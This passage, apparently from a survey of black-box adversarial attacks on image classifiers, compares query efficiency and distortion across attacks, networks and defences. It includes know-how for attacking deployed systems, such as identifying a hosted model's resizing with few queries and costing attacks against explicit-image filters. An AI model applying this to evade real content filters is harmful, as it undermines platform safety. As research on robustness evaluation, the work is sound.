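| PPBA, scores | 43 | 65 | 63 | 119 |
| Square Attack, scores | 65 | 79 | 72 | 143 |
| NES, scores | 267 | 395 | 387 | 600 |
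| SignFlip, labels | 205 | 203 | 202 | 211 |
| RayS, labels | 510 | 512 | 497 | 513 |
| HopSkipJump, labels | 2,080 | 1,906 | 1,876 | 2,031 |

Score-based attacks need more than twice as many queries on Inception-v3 as on VGG-19, while label-only attacks need nearly the same number on both. RayS therefore needs about eight times as many queries as Square Attack on VGG-19 but less than four times as many on Inception-v3. One possible reason is that a label-only attack spends many queries approaching the original image from a distant starting point, and the number it needs for this depends little on the network.

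On ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues compared five architectures by dividing the average query count by the success rate, which understates the effect of failed attacks. For most attacks, this ratio was higher on ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, and on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Inception-v3's ratio sometimes matched or exceeded theirs, for example against Sign-OPT and Bandits. The difference between newer and older networks may again come from their decision regions, which in the dbViz pictures are larger and more continuous for the newer networks and have more fragmented boundaries for the older ones.

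But these networks differ in accuracy as well as architecture. ViT-B/16 classifies 81% of the clean images correctly and ResNet-50 76%, and a more accurate model may place its boundaries further from the images. The paper also names ConvNeXt-T in the text but the larger ConvNeXt-S in its list of models, so which one it tested is unclear. Networks trained to resist attack differ even more, and *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) argues that the conclusions of earlier benchmarks do not hold for them.

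Image size is another reason not to apply the CIFAR-10 ratios to ImageNet. Zheng and colleagues resized ImageNet images to widths between 32 and 400 pixels and found that untargeted ℓ∞ attacks succeeded less often on the smaller ones. They suggest that an attacker with fewer input values to change has to go further to reach the boundary. The same ℓ∞ budget also allows a shorter ℓ2 distance on smaller images, since changing every value by 0.03 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.7 at 32 pixels and 20.8 at 400.

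## Ranking hard-label attacks against one another

BlackboxBench ranks hard-label attacks at one perturbation size per norm, so it can't show whether the order changes as the attacks make more queries. Xu and colleagues tested this better when they compared ARS-OPT with 13 earlier attacks. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on Inception-v4 and on Swin Transformer. For each network, they recorded the mean ℓ2 distortion at five query budgets for untargeted attacks and seven for targeted ones. All targeted attacks on a given class started from the same image.

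### The order changes with the budget and the network

Four of the 13 earlier attacks use a surrogate model, so the table leaves them out. AHA uses the results of its past queries to guide later ones. GeoDA has no targeted version. ARS-OPT-S is ARS-OPT restricted to a subspace of 3 × 56 × 56 dimensions.

| Attack | Subspace | Inception-v4, untargeted, 2,000 queries | 10,000 | Swin, untargeted, 2,000 | 10,000 | Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 | Swin, targeted, 20,000 |
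|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | no | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 | 19.52 | 12.75 |
| Tangent Attack | no | 42.23 | 11.69 | 46.73 | 10.51 | 17.32 | 12.89 |
| Sign-OPT | no | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 | 16.28 | 19.95 |
| GeoDA | no | 20.12 | 9.69 | 36.92 | 19.12 | – | – |
| Evolutionary Attack | no | 42.66 | 10.84 | 49.24 | 15.74 | 15.61 | 16.56 |
| SurFree | no | 38.48 | 13.82 | 34.28 | 13.06 | 23.15 | 18.73 |
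| ARS-OPT | no | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 | 12.69 | 6.96 |
| AHA | yes | 42.06 | 8.52 | 46.76 | 17.02 | 8.12 | 13.72 |
| QEBA | yes | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 | 9.25 | 8.91 |
| CGBA-H | yes | 15.12 | 4.10 | 29.24 | 7.81 | 11.56 | 10.83 |
| ARS-OPT-S | yes | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 | 7.38 | 3.79 |

Among the seven attacks that search the full space, Sign-OPT has the highest distortion after 2,000 queries and the lowest after 10,000 in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4. SurFree drops from second-best to worst over the same range. Which of the two looks better therefore depends on the query budget a paper reports.

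Which attack produces less distortion depends on the network as well as the query budget. On Inception-v4, GeoDA produces less than HopSkipJump at all five budgets. On Swin Transformer, GeoDA leads at 2,000 queries but is behind by 4,000 (28.03 against 27.32), and at 10,000 its distortion is 1.8 times HopSkipJump's. The likely cause is the shape of the decision boundary. *GeoDA* (2020) assumes a flat boundary, and Reza and colleagues note that the attack becomes less effective where the boundary curves. Swin Transformer's boundary may be more curved than Inception-v4's, but the distortions alone can't confirm that.

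The ranking changes again for targeted attacks. After 20,000 queries, Sign-OPT beats HopSkipJump on Inception-v4 but has the highest distortion of all the attacks on Swin Transformer. Sign-OPT was ahead of HopSkipJump there at 4,000 queries and about level at 6,000, but by 20,000 HopSkipJump had cut its distortion by a further 58% and Sign-OPT by only 35%.

Averaging the raw distortions on the two networks would not settle the order, because they are on different scales and the average would depend mostly on Swin Transformer. Inception-v4 takes 299-pixel images and Swin Transformer takes 224-pixel ones. GeoDA's distortion of 9.69 on Inception-v4 would change each value by about 4.8/255 if spread evenly over the image, while its 19.12 on Swin Transformer would change each by about 12.6/255.

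Xu and colleagues say their method surpasses 13 state-of-the-art attacks. Among attacks that don't use a surrogate model, this is true on Swin Transformer at every query budget. It is also true for targeted attacks on Inception-v4 from 6,000 queries onwards, though AHA does better at smaller budgets. It isn't true for untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, where QEBA, from 2020, has lower distortion than their ARS-OPT-S at all five budgets. Xu and colleagues lead there only with PARS-OPT, which uses surrogates.

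### Separating the search rule from the subspace

QEBA modifies HopSkipJump by sampling search directions from a subspace, and ARS-OPT-S modifies ARS-OPT in much the same way. Comparing the four attacks makes it possible to estimate how much of a gain in query efficiency comes from the search rule and how much from the subspace.

| Mean ℓ2 distortion | HopSkipJump | QEBA (HopSkipJump in a subspace) | ARS-OPT | ARS-OPT-S |
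|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, untargeted, 10,000 queries | 11.65 | 3.66 | 9.30 | 3.92 |
| Swin, untargeted, 10,000 | 10.64 | 7.02 | 7.21 | 3.99 |
| Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 | 19.52 | 9.25 | 12.69 | 7.38 |
| Swin, targeted, 20,000 | 12.75 | 8.91 | 6.96 | 3.79 |

In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, using the subspace cuts the distortion by a factor of 2.4 to 3.2. Replacing HopSkipJump's search rule with ARS-OPT's cuts it by a factor of 1.25 in the full space but slightly raises it in the subspace. In untargeted attacks on Swin Transformer, each change cuts the distortion by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. In targeted attacks on Swin Transformer, changing the search rule reduces the distortion more than using the subspace does.

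In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, HopSkipJump reaches a distortion of 11.65 after 10,000 queries. ARS-OPT reaches nearly the same distortion, 11.68, after 8,000, so momentum saves about 20% of the queries. ARS-OPT-S and QEBA are both below 10.4 after 4,000, a saving of more than 60%. Momentum therefore accounts for less than half of ARS-OPT-S's gain over HopSkipJump.

The split is approximate, since QEBA's subspace may not match the one in ARS-OPT-S. It is also unclear which attacks in the comparison used a subspace. The table by Xu and colleagues lists the Evolutionary Attack as searching the full space, but the original version searches small patterns and enlarges them by bilinear interpolation. Either they ran the attack without this main component or the label is wrong.

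### What a better start is worth

Targeted attacks start far from the original image, so a better starting point can save many queries. Swaminathan and Akgün, in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, introduce an attack called TEA that works only on this first stretch. It assumes that a classifier recognises the target picture largely by its edges:

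1. Find the edges in the target picture with a Sobel filter, which detects sharp changes in brightness, and blur them into a mask M whose values are highest at the edges.
2. Move the picture towards the original image, changing each pixel in proportion to 1 − M, so that the edges change least. Lengthen the step by 10% after each success, and stop when the label changes.
3. Choose random patches where the two images still differ a lot, and move each one towards the original in the same way, keeping the change if the target label survives.
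4. After 25 failures in a row, hand the image to CGBA-H.

The handover came after 554 to 602 queries on average, depending on the network. These are median ℓ2 distortions over 1,000 pairs of images:

| Queries | ResNet-50: CGBA-H | AHA | TEA, then CGBA-H | ViT: CGBA-H | AHA | TEA, then CGBA-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58.8 | 52.1 | 41.1 | 49.4 | 49.5 | 38.5 |
| 5,000 | 22.8 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 18.6 | 22.2 | 18.5 |
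| 10,000 | 10.2 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| 20,000 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 7.4 | 5.0 |

On ResNet-50, starting CGBA-H with TEA saves a roughly fixed number of queries. Interpolating between the published budgets, CGBA-H alone needs 1,200 to 1,400 more queries to reach the same distortion, whether the comparison is made at 1,000 queries or 15,000. That is more than half of the queries CGBA-H needs alone in the first case and less than a tenth in the second. On ViT the saving is about 900 queries at first and disappears by 5,000. The headline saving of nearly 70% is measured at the most favourable point, a 60% cut in distance, which took TEA 251 queries on average and AHA 845.

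GuidedRay, the targeted ℓ∞ attack by Yuan and colleagues, focuses on finding a first direction. It alters a picture of the target class by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or shifting its colours. It then takes the sign of the change needed at each input value to move from the original image to the altered picture, and uses these signs as the direction. It tests one point along this direction, at the same ℓ2 distance from the original as the altered picture. If the classifier returns the target class, GuidedRay runs a boundary search along that direction and continues with the block-flipping search from RayS. If not, it tries another alteration.

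The attacker can also supply several pictures of the target class. These are success rates on 1,000 ImageNet images, with DenseNet-121 as the target model and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2:

| Attack and number of target pictures | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, 1 | 15.0% | 18.3% | 25.5% | 35.5% |
| GuidedRay, 1 | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |
| GuidedRay, 3 | 27.5% | 38.1% | 53.1% | 57.9% |
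| GuidedRay, 10 | 31.3% | 43.3% | 64.7% | 71.4% |
| GuidedRay, 30 | 36.2% | 50.9% | 71.3% | 77.4% |

With one picture each, GuidedRay leads HopSkipJump by 4.7 points after 5,000 queries. Giving GuidedRay another 29 pictures adds 37.2 points, so the number of pictures matters about eight times as much here as the choice between the two attacks. Yuan and colleagues did not give the other attacks extra pictures, although Reza and colleagues had already shown that trying 50 pictures and keeping the best one greatly helps an ordinary boundary attack.

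Two ablations confirm that most of the improvement comes from the starting direction. On CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries, RayS succeeded on 38.9% of images, and GuidedRay, which keeps the RayS search but changes the start, succeeded on 81.0%. Replacing that search with random block flips lowered the success rate only to 69.5%. On CIFAR-100, RayS improved only modestly when it started from a single fixed direction taken from a target picture, so the gain comes from trying many varied directions at one query each.

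The starting direction matters less in untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as success. On ImageNet, GuidedRay and RayS reached untargeted success rates of 93.9% and 93.4% after 5,000 queries. A good starting direction can still shorten an untargeted attack by reducing the initial distance to the decision boundary. Liu and colleagues measured the median ℓ2 distance to ResNet-50's boundary as 46.7 along Gaussian noise, 54.2 towards a random image of another class, and 26.1 along DPAttack's frequency-based starting direction.

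### Tuning, images and random seeds

DACES, from *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* by Duwe, Münz and Hoos, replaces the single candidate of the Evolutionary Attack with a population. In each round it draws 23 perturbations from a Gaussian distribution, ranks them by distance from the original image, with those that fail to fool the classifier last, and shifts the distribution towards the best ones. On ImageNet it searches low-resolution patterns. DACES queries only the closest candidate while the population is far from the boundary, about six when it is nearer, and all 23 only in the last stage. This allows 80% more rounds on the same query budget.

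Duwe and colleagues tuned DACES with an automatic configuration tool but ran its four rivals with their original settings. Without tuning, DACES did worse at small query budgets and about the same after 10,000 queries. Part of its early advantage therefore comes from tuning, and its rivals might have gained as much from tuning. The table gives the median ℓ2 distortion in untargeted attacks, averaged over seven ImageNet networks, three of them trained to resist attack.

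| Attack | 1,000 queries | 10,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle Attack | 8.91 | 6.12 | 5.46 |
| CGBA-H | 19.67 | 7.38 | 3.77 |
| DACES | 20.08 | 2.38 | 1.58 |
| HopSkipJump | 21.95 | 4.35 | 2.67 |
| Evolutionary Attack | 41.98 | 3.84 | 1.76 |

Triangle Attack ranks first at 1,000 queries and last at 30,000, while the Evolutionary Attack rises from last to second. The ranking also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, HopSkipJump beat DACES on all three convolutional networks.

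Duwe and colleagues averaged DACES over ten random seeds on 200 images, a more careful test than in most of these papers. To check whether 200 images were enough, they ran 800 more on four of the networks. The area under the curve of distortion against queries differed by only 0.3% on average between the two sets. On ResNet-50, the attacks largely agreed on which images were hard, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.90, so testing all attacks on the same images removes much of the noise from a comparison.

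The attacks still reach different distances on individual images. In 800 combinations of image and network, DACES and CGBA-H ended within 10% of each other only 14 times. Running all five attacks and keeping the best result would give an average distortion of 1.44 on the seven networks, compared with 2.26 without DACES. Most of this 55% gap comes from an adversarially trained ResNet-101, where the distortion without DACES is 5.81. Without that network, the gap is about 23%.

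Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Square Attack's query counts varied more between random seeds on an adversarially trained MNIST model than on an ordinary ImageNet network. They suggested that a lucky start matters more when a model is hard to fool. Results from one seed are therefore least reliable on the models that are hardest to fool.

DACES was also the fastest on a graphics processor. With 30,000 queries per ImageNet image, it took 25 seconds, compared with 75 for CGBA-H, 126 for Triangle Attack and 301 for the Evolutionary Attack. It is faster largely because it submits candidates in groups, which suits a model running on the attacker's own hardware. On an online service that allows 1,800 requests a minute, 30,000 queries take about 17 minutes with any of these attacks.

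### Whether two papers get the same number

Two papers that run the same attack on the same kind of network should get roughly the same results. Reza and colleagues measured median ℓ2 distortions on ResNet-50, which readers can check against later papers. In the table, the later figures come from Duwe and colleagues for untargeted attacks and from Swaminathan and Akgün for targeted ones.

| ResNet-50, median ℓ2 distortion | Reza, 1,000 queries | Later paper, 1,000 | Reza, 10,000 | Later paper, 10,000 |
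|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 13.42 | 15.96 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| Triangle Attack, untargeted | 6.26 | 6.10 | – | 4.40 |
| CGBA-H, untargeted | 5.78 | 19.80 | 0.91 | 8.84 |
| CGBA-H, targeted | 56.01 | 58.82 | 9.47 | 10.21 |
| CGBA, targeted | 78.99 | 80.71 | 17.26 | 22.09 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 64.27 | 86.80 | 17.68 | 81.62 |

Independent teams can reproduce some hard-label results closely. HopSkipJump's untargeted distortion after 10,000 queries is 2.49 in both papers, and CGBA-H's targeted distortions differ by no more than 8%.

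The mismatches are too large to be chance. Duwe and colleagues report nearly ten times the distortion that Reza and colleagues found for CGBA-H in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50. They left out the original CGBA because it failed in most cases, although it reached a distortion of 0.86 after 10,000 queries on the same architecture in Reza and colleagues' tests. They suggest that how well CGBA-H does depends on the curvature of each network's boundary. A fault in the set-up is at least as plausible, and it would affect the ranking. DACES leads on ResNet-50 with a distortion of 1.63 after 10,000 queries, but CGBA-H would lead if it had matched its earlier 0.91.

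HopSkipJump's targeted result in the TEA paper also looks faulty. On VGG-16, its median stays at exactly 85.219 from 5,000 to 20,000 queries, so the attack had stopped working. The same paper's table for the first 600 queries appears to have some entries in the wrong columns. CGBA-H's median on ResNet-50 rises from 79.3 at 200 queries to 86.2 at 300, then falls to 66.8 at 602, but the distance of the best image found so far cannot increase. Moving the entries for AHA, CGBA and CGBA-H one column along in the affected rows gives three smoothly falling curves.

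Results in the ℓ∞ norm are similarly mixed. With a perturbation budget of 0.05 on ResNet-50, Chen and Gu reported 19.9% success for HopSkipJump, and Liu and colleagues reported 21.0%. Liu and colleagues found that RayS averaged 522 queries, which is close to the figure in the RayS paper but less than half the figure in the paper that introduced ADBA.

A newer attack can also look much weaker in someone else's tests. TtBA beat most earlier attacks in the tests by Wang and colleagues. In the ℓ∞ test by Liu and colleagues, it was slightly behind HopSkipJump at 500 queries. Within 5,000 queries it succeeded on 67.5% of images, well above HopSkipJump, but RayS and ADBA succeeded on all of them. Rankings can change with the dataset too. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, Bounce, a 2024 attack that estimates the boundary's normal, beat HopSkipJump by 17.7 points in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 at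 5,000 queries but lost to it by 6.5 points on ImageNet.

None of the papers that introduced ARS-OPT, DACES, TEA, DPAttack and GuidedRay tests any of the other four attacks. They all use HopSkipJump as a baseline, but its results vary too much between papers to be used to compare the five attacks indirectly. Published results therefore don't yet establish which of the five is best.

### Judging a claimed improvement

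Six checks cover most of the ways a claimed improvement can be misleading. GuidedRay, from September 2026, is a good example to apply them to because its paper includes more ablations than most.

1. Every attack should face the same images. Yuan and colleagues chose 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset and a random target class for each, so GuidedRay passes.
2. Every attack should have the same start. Four of the five rivals received the same target picture as GuidedRay. RayS received none, and its 0% on ImageNet reflects that. The rows with 3 to 30 pictures have no counterpart among the rivals, so only the single-picture rows support a ranking.
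3. The rivals should search an equally small space and suit the norm. GuidedRay begins by flipping large blocks of neighbouring values, which gives it some of the benefit of a subspace. Its rivals include neither QEBA nor CGBA-H, which did much better than HopSkipJump in the comparison by Xu and colleagues. Sign-OPT, which Chen and Gu describe as an ℓ2 method, is a weak rival in an ℓ∞ test.
4. The results should cover a range of query budgets. GuidedRay leads at 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries on all three datasets. On ImageNet it reaches 20% success after 641 queries, compared with 1,557 for HopSkipJump. The rivals are catching up on CIFAR-10, where Bounce trails by 28.0 points at 3,000 queries and by 11.5 at 5,000, and the comparison stops there.
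5. The attack should lead on several kinds of network. The undefended targets are ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, both convolutional. The changes of order between Inception-v4 and Swin Transformer are a reason to want a vision transformer as well.
6. The paper should report the spread, or give enough detail to estimate it. Yuan and colleagues ran one trial per image and give no error bars. If the two attacks' results are treated as independent, the difference between two success rates on 1,000 images has a standard error of about two points here. The 11.5-point lead over Bounce on CIFAR-10 is far outside that. The 4.7-point lead over HopSkipJump on ImageNet is about two standard errors, and the 2.1-point lead at 500 queries could easily be chance.

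The ImageNet budget of ε = 0.2 lets every pixel value change by 51 steps out of 255, four times as much as the 0.05 that Chen and Gu used. GuidedRay found a usable direction on 42.0% of ImageNet images within 10,000 queries and succeeded on 40.2% within 5,000, so for almost every image with a usable direction, the perturbation ended up within the budget. At this ε, the experiment measures how often an attack finds a direction but hardly tests how well it shrinks the perturbation afterwards.

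Some of the GuidedRay paper's figures are also inconsistent. On ImageNet, its one-query test accepted 47.2% of the directions taken directly from a target picture. A sweep of 200 distances along such directions reached the target class only 10.1% of the time, and the full search, with thousands of attempts per image, succeeded on only 42.0% of images. The sweep clips the image to valid pixel values but the formula for the one-query test does not, which may explain part of the difference.

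GuidedRay's lead is convincing for targeted ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 with one target image and up to 5,000 queries. On ImageNet, the lead is smaller and was measured with a very large perturbation budget. The obvious next test is to give a rival such as HopSkipJump the same starting direction as GuidedRay and compare the two at ε = 0.05.

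## Defended and deployed classifiers

Nearly all the query counts so far come from undefended networks that receive each image unaltered and always give the same answer to it. Defended and commercial classifiers often alter the image before classifying it and vary their answers to the same image. Attacks on them usually need more queries, but for different reasons, which an evaluator has to separate to interpret a count.

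### Adversarially trained models

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the images. For some images, the nearest adversarial example is then further away than ε, so an attack at that ε fails however many queries it makes. As q grows, the success rate S(ε, q) therefore levels off at the share of images that have an adversarial example within ε. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, this share is close to 100% at the usual values of ε. On the model that leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ ranking, AutoAttack found adversarial examples for only 19.6% of images.

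The usual correction for failures, which counts each one as the full query budget, hides most of the difference between attacks when the ceiling on success is low. Suppose the ceiling is 20%, the budget is 10,000 queries, and two attacks both reach the ceiling, one averaging 200 queries per success and the other 2,000. Their corrected averages are 8,040 and 8,400, so a tenfold difference shrinks to less than 5%. Averaging only over images that a strong gradient attack can break within ε is better, because adversarial examples are known to exist for those images and any failure is due to the search.

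The BlackboxBench leaderboard includes two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and the RND defence, which adds random noise to each input. The table gives results for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 0.03 with at most 10,000 queries, and its averages cover only successful attacks. The undefended network is ResNet-50. Success rates on the second adversarially trained network are within about four percentage points of those shown for the first.

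| Attack | What it sees | Undefended, ASR | Adversarially trained, ASR | Adversarially trained, AQN | Noise, ASR | Noise, AQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPBA | Scores | 99.1% | 58.1% | 677 | 83.7% | 559 |
| Square Attack | Scores | 98.6% | 53.4% | 1,085 | 81.2% | 735 |
| Bandits | Scores | 98.8% | 38.4% | 1,498 | 52.3% | 214 |
| NES | Scores | 99.8% | 21.8% | 712 | 94.2% | 844 |
| RayS | Labels | 100% | 79% | 2,216 | 75% | 876 |
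| SignFlip | Labels | 100% | 77% | 1,102 | 46% | 565 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 91% | 55% | 2,751 | 49% | 3,371 |
| Sign-OPT | Labels | 96% | 31% | 1,878 | 0% | – |
| MCG | Scores and a surrogate | 100% | 95.6% | 635 | 96.2% | 166 |

On the adversarially trained network, the success rate of every attack except MCG falls by at least 20 percentage points. PPBA's average query count rises tenfold, from 65 to 677, and RayS's rises fourfold, from 512 to 2,216. These figures understate the increases because the averages now cover only the easier images. Targeted attacks do even worse. With up to 100,000 queries, PPBA and Square Attack each broke about 11% of images in the ℓ∞ norm, and NES broke none.

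The drop in success is credible, but the ranking in the table is not. If RayS breaks 79% of the images, at least 79% have an adversarial example within ε, and PPBA mostly fails because its search doesn't find one. The targeted ℓ2 results are stranger, because Triangle Attack, which sees only labels, succeeds on 85% of images, while the score-based PPBA and Square Attack succeed on 7%. An attacker can always ignore the scores, so the information each query returns can't explain the gap. A looser stopping distance for the hard-label attacks would produce this pattern. Running AutoAttack on the same networks at the same ε would show how many images can be broken at all.

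Ordinary surrogate models are also much less useful for attacking adversarially trained classifiers. In one of the leaderboard's transfer tables, apparently for untargeted attacks, perturbations made on a ResNet-50 fool an undefended Wide ResNet 80.1% of the time with the basic method and 99.9% with the best one. Against an adversarially trained network of the same architecture, the same methods succeed 32.9% and 34.0% of the time. Zheng and colleagues observe that adversarial examples transfer better between models trained with the same strategy.

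Xu and colleagues ran untargeted ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet models that were adversarially trained or defended with MIMIR. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate for their own PARS-OPT and the earlier Prior-OPT. They plot distortion and success against queries and report that their methods do best. PARS-OPT's lead over attacks without surrogates is partly due to a well-chosen prior, because the surrogate was also a defended model.

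Their success threshold, an ℓ2 distance of 12.3 on a 224-pixel image, is also loose for this purpose. The surrogate's training covered ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, which amount to an ℓ2 distance of at most 6.1. If the targets had similar training, many of the successes would lie outside the region the defence was meant to protect. Reporting success rates at several thresholds, including the training budget, would distinguish successes inside that region from those outside it.

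### Noisy answers

Random noise leaves the underlying network's boundary where it was but makes the answers near it unreliable. Suppose the classifier adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν to every input value before it computes a label. Near a flat boundary only the noise component perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that component has standard deviation ν in any dimension. An image at a perpendicular distance t inside the adversarial region therefore gets a wrong label with probability

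$$P(\text{wrong label}) = N(t/\nu),$$

where N is the cumulative normal distribution. At ν = 0.02, the probability is 50% on the boundary, 84% at a distance of 0.02 and 98% at 0.04.

A binary search quickly reaches points near the decision boundary, where the classifier's answers are least reliable. In the HopSkipJump search that narrows an interval of 40 in 26 queries, suppose the search line meets the boundary at a shallow angle, so that moving 1 along the line changes the image's distance from the boundary by only 0.1. After eight halvings the interval is 0.16 long, and no point in it is more than 0.016 from the boundary, so the remaining 18 answers carry little information. If an answer is wrong, the search discards the half that contains the boundary and never returns to it.

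The gradient estimate degrades even more. HopSkipJump's probes in that example are 0.00027 long and typically move the image 0.0000007 towards or away from the boundary, which changes the chance of a wrong label by about 0.001 percentage points. OPT multiplies any error in a measured distance by 200, so an error of 0.2 becomes an error of 40 in the slope.

The BlackboxBench figures fit this account. OPT and Sign-OPT, which depend on boundary searches, have a success rate of 0 under noise in all four settings, though OPT also scores 0 without a defence in the targeted ℓ∞ setting. The Boundary Attack and the Evolutionary Attack score 0 in both ℓ2 settings, probably because they accept each step based on only one or two answers. HopSkipJump still succeeds on 49% of images in the untargeted ℓ∞ setting and 43% in the untargeted ℓ2 setting. RayS also runs binary searches, but its success rate falls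 by only 25 percentage points, perhaps because flipping a large block of signs changes the distance by more than the noise does.

Noise also changes the ranking of the score-based attacks. On the adversarially trained network, NES has the lowest success rate of the score-based attacks in the table, but under noise it has the highest of those that don't use a surrogate. In the untargeted ℓ2 setting, it succeeds on 91% of images under noise, against 47.5% for PPBA and 39.2% for Square Attack. NES averages many score differences at every step, so much of the noise cancels. PPBA and Square Attack compare single queries, so noise can produce one misleadingly good score that later candidates fail to beat.

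Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, cite two studies in which small amounts of input noise impeded every existing hard-label attack. They add that defences that preprocess the input have largely failed against attackers with access to gradients. The ratio $D_i(q)/d^*_i$, an attack's distortion divided by the smallest known distortion, can show whether a defence makes the classifier more robust or only hinders the attack, because adversarial training raises both distortions while noise mainly raises the attack's.

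On a noisy classifier, one wrong label may be due to chance, so success needs a different definition. An evaluator can submit each final image 100 times and report the share of wrong labels, which has a standard error of at most five percentage points. The clean image needs the same test, and the queries for both tests should be counted separately from the attack's own.

### Resizing, cropping and compression

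Deployed systems usually resize or crop an image before the network sees it. Many different images then produce the same network input, so an attack that ignores this step wastes queries on changes that have no effect. Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much this weakens HopSkipJump on an ImageNet ResNet-18, tuning the attack separately for each case. The table gives mean ℓ2 distortions for untargeted attacks, measured on the image as submitted.

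| Processing before the network | HopSkipJump, unchanged | HopSkipJump, adapted to the processing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Reduce to 4 bits per value | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

The unchanged attack needs a larger perturbation against the nearest-pixel method because that method keeps only about one pixel in 21, so roughly 95% of the perturbation has no effect. If the perturbation is spread evenly, its ℓ2 length should grow by a factor of 1,024/224, or 4.57. The measured increase, from 3.6 to 16.5, is a factor of 4.58. For cropping, the predicted factor is 1.14 and the measured factor is 1.17.

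The choice of ε can hide this loss completely. The threshold √(0.001·d) rises from 12.3 at 224 pixels to 56.1 at 1,024, by the same factor of 4.57, so the unchanged attack would appear to do about as well as before. Under a fixed ℓ2 threshold of 5, the average attack would go from success to failure. An evaluator therefore has to state the resolution of both the submitted image and the network's input.

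JPEG compression gives the most misleading result. Under the unchanged attack, the compressed system looks about 2.5 times harder to fool than the bare network, but the adapted attack needs less than half the distortion it would need without compression. Extra queries don't make up for not adapting the attack. In targeted QEBA attacks, distortion levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the unchanged attack never got distortion as low as the adapted attack did.

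*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that many earlier papers on transfer attacks fed adversarial images straight into the target network, skipping its usual resizing and cropping. The attacks were weaker when these steps were included, so leaving them out may overstate how vulnerable a system is.

### Tests on commercial interfaces

Sitawarin and colleagues also tested how many queries it takes to learn how a hosted model processes its input images. They randomly sampled ten ImageNet classifiers available through Hugging Face's API. Without assuming anything about the image size, identifying the resizing step took 632 queries on average, with a standard deviation of 543. When only commonly used sizes were candidates, it took about 49. Identifying cropping took 52 queries, and identifying JPEG compression took 70.

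An attacker makes these queries only once per system, so an evaluator should report them separately from the count per image. Spread over 1,000 images, 632 queries add less than one query per image, but they use up most of a 1,000-query budget for an attacker with a single image.

Published tests on commercial services are much smaller than those on research models. Brendel and colleagues covered only two models, and Guo and colleagues only 50 images. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* includes commercial interfaces among its test targets and reports that its attack beats earlier ones, especially at small query budgets. Such tests show that an attack can work outside the laboratory, but they are a poor basis for ranking attacks because an outside tester can't compute the smallest distortion with gradients and a provider can replace the model between two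 runs. A useful report states the date, the submitted resolution, the number of images, the distortion reached at several query counts, and whether resubmitting an identical image returned an identical answer.

### When queries cost different amounts

A query count treats every query as equally expensive, which may be wrong for a system that penalises some answers. On a platform that filters explicit images, a query that the filter flags may bring a sanction, while one that passes costs almost nothing. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2026), in *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry*, measure total cost instead:

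$$\text{total cost} = c^{*} \cdot N_{\text{source}} + N_{\text{other}}.$$

Here $N_{\text{source}}$ is the number of queries that the classifier assigns to the image's original class, $N_{\text{other}}$ is the number it assigns to any other class, and $c^{*}$ is the weight of an original-class query relative to an other-class query. When $c^{*} = 1$, the total is the ordinary query count.

An earlier version, *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), gives figures for estimating $c^{*}$. The social network X allowed 2,400 posts a day per account and suspended accounts after roughly five to ten violations. If suspension after ten violations is treated as equivalent to using up the daily limit, one flagged query counts as much as 240 others. With a limit of five violations, the figure is 480.

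The paper also compares standard, unmodified attacks under this measure. The next table gives median ℓ2 distortions for one of the paper's ImageNet models. The third column is an estimate that assumes half of all queries fall in the original class, which is about the share the paper gives for existing attacks.

| $c^{*}$ | Total cost allowed | Queries this buys | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | SurFree | CGBA |
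|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | about 6,700 | 2.24 | 2.80 | 4.09 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 2.77 | 3.21 | 5.19 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 150,000 | about 3,000 | 4.66 | 4.02 | 5.21 | 2.22 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | about 500 | 23.72 | 10.80 | 17.49 | 9.97 |

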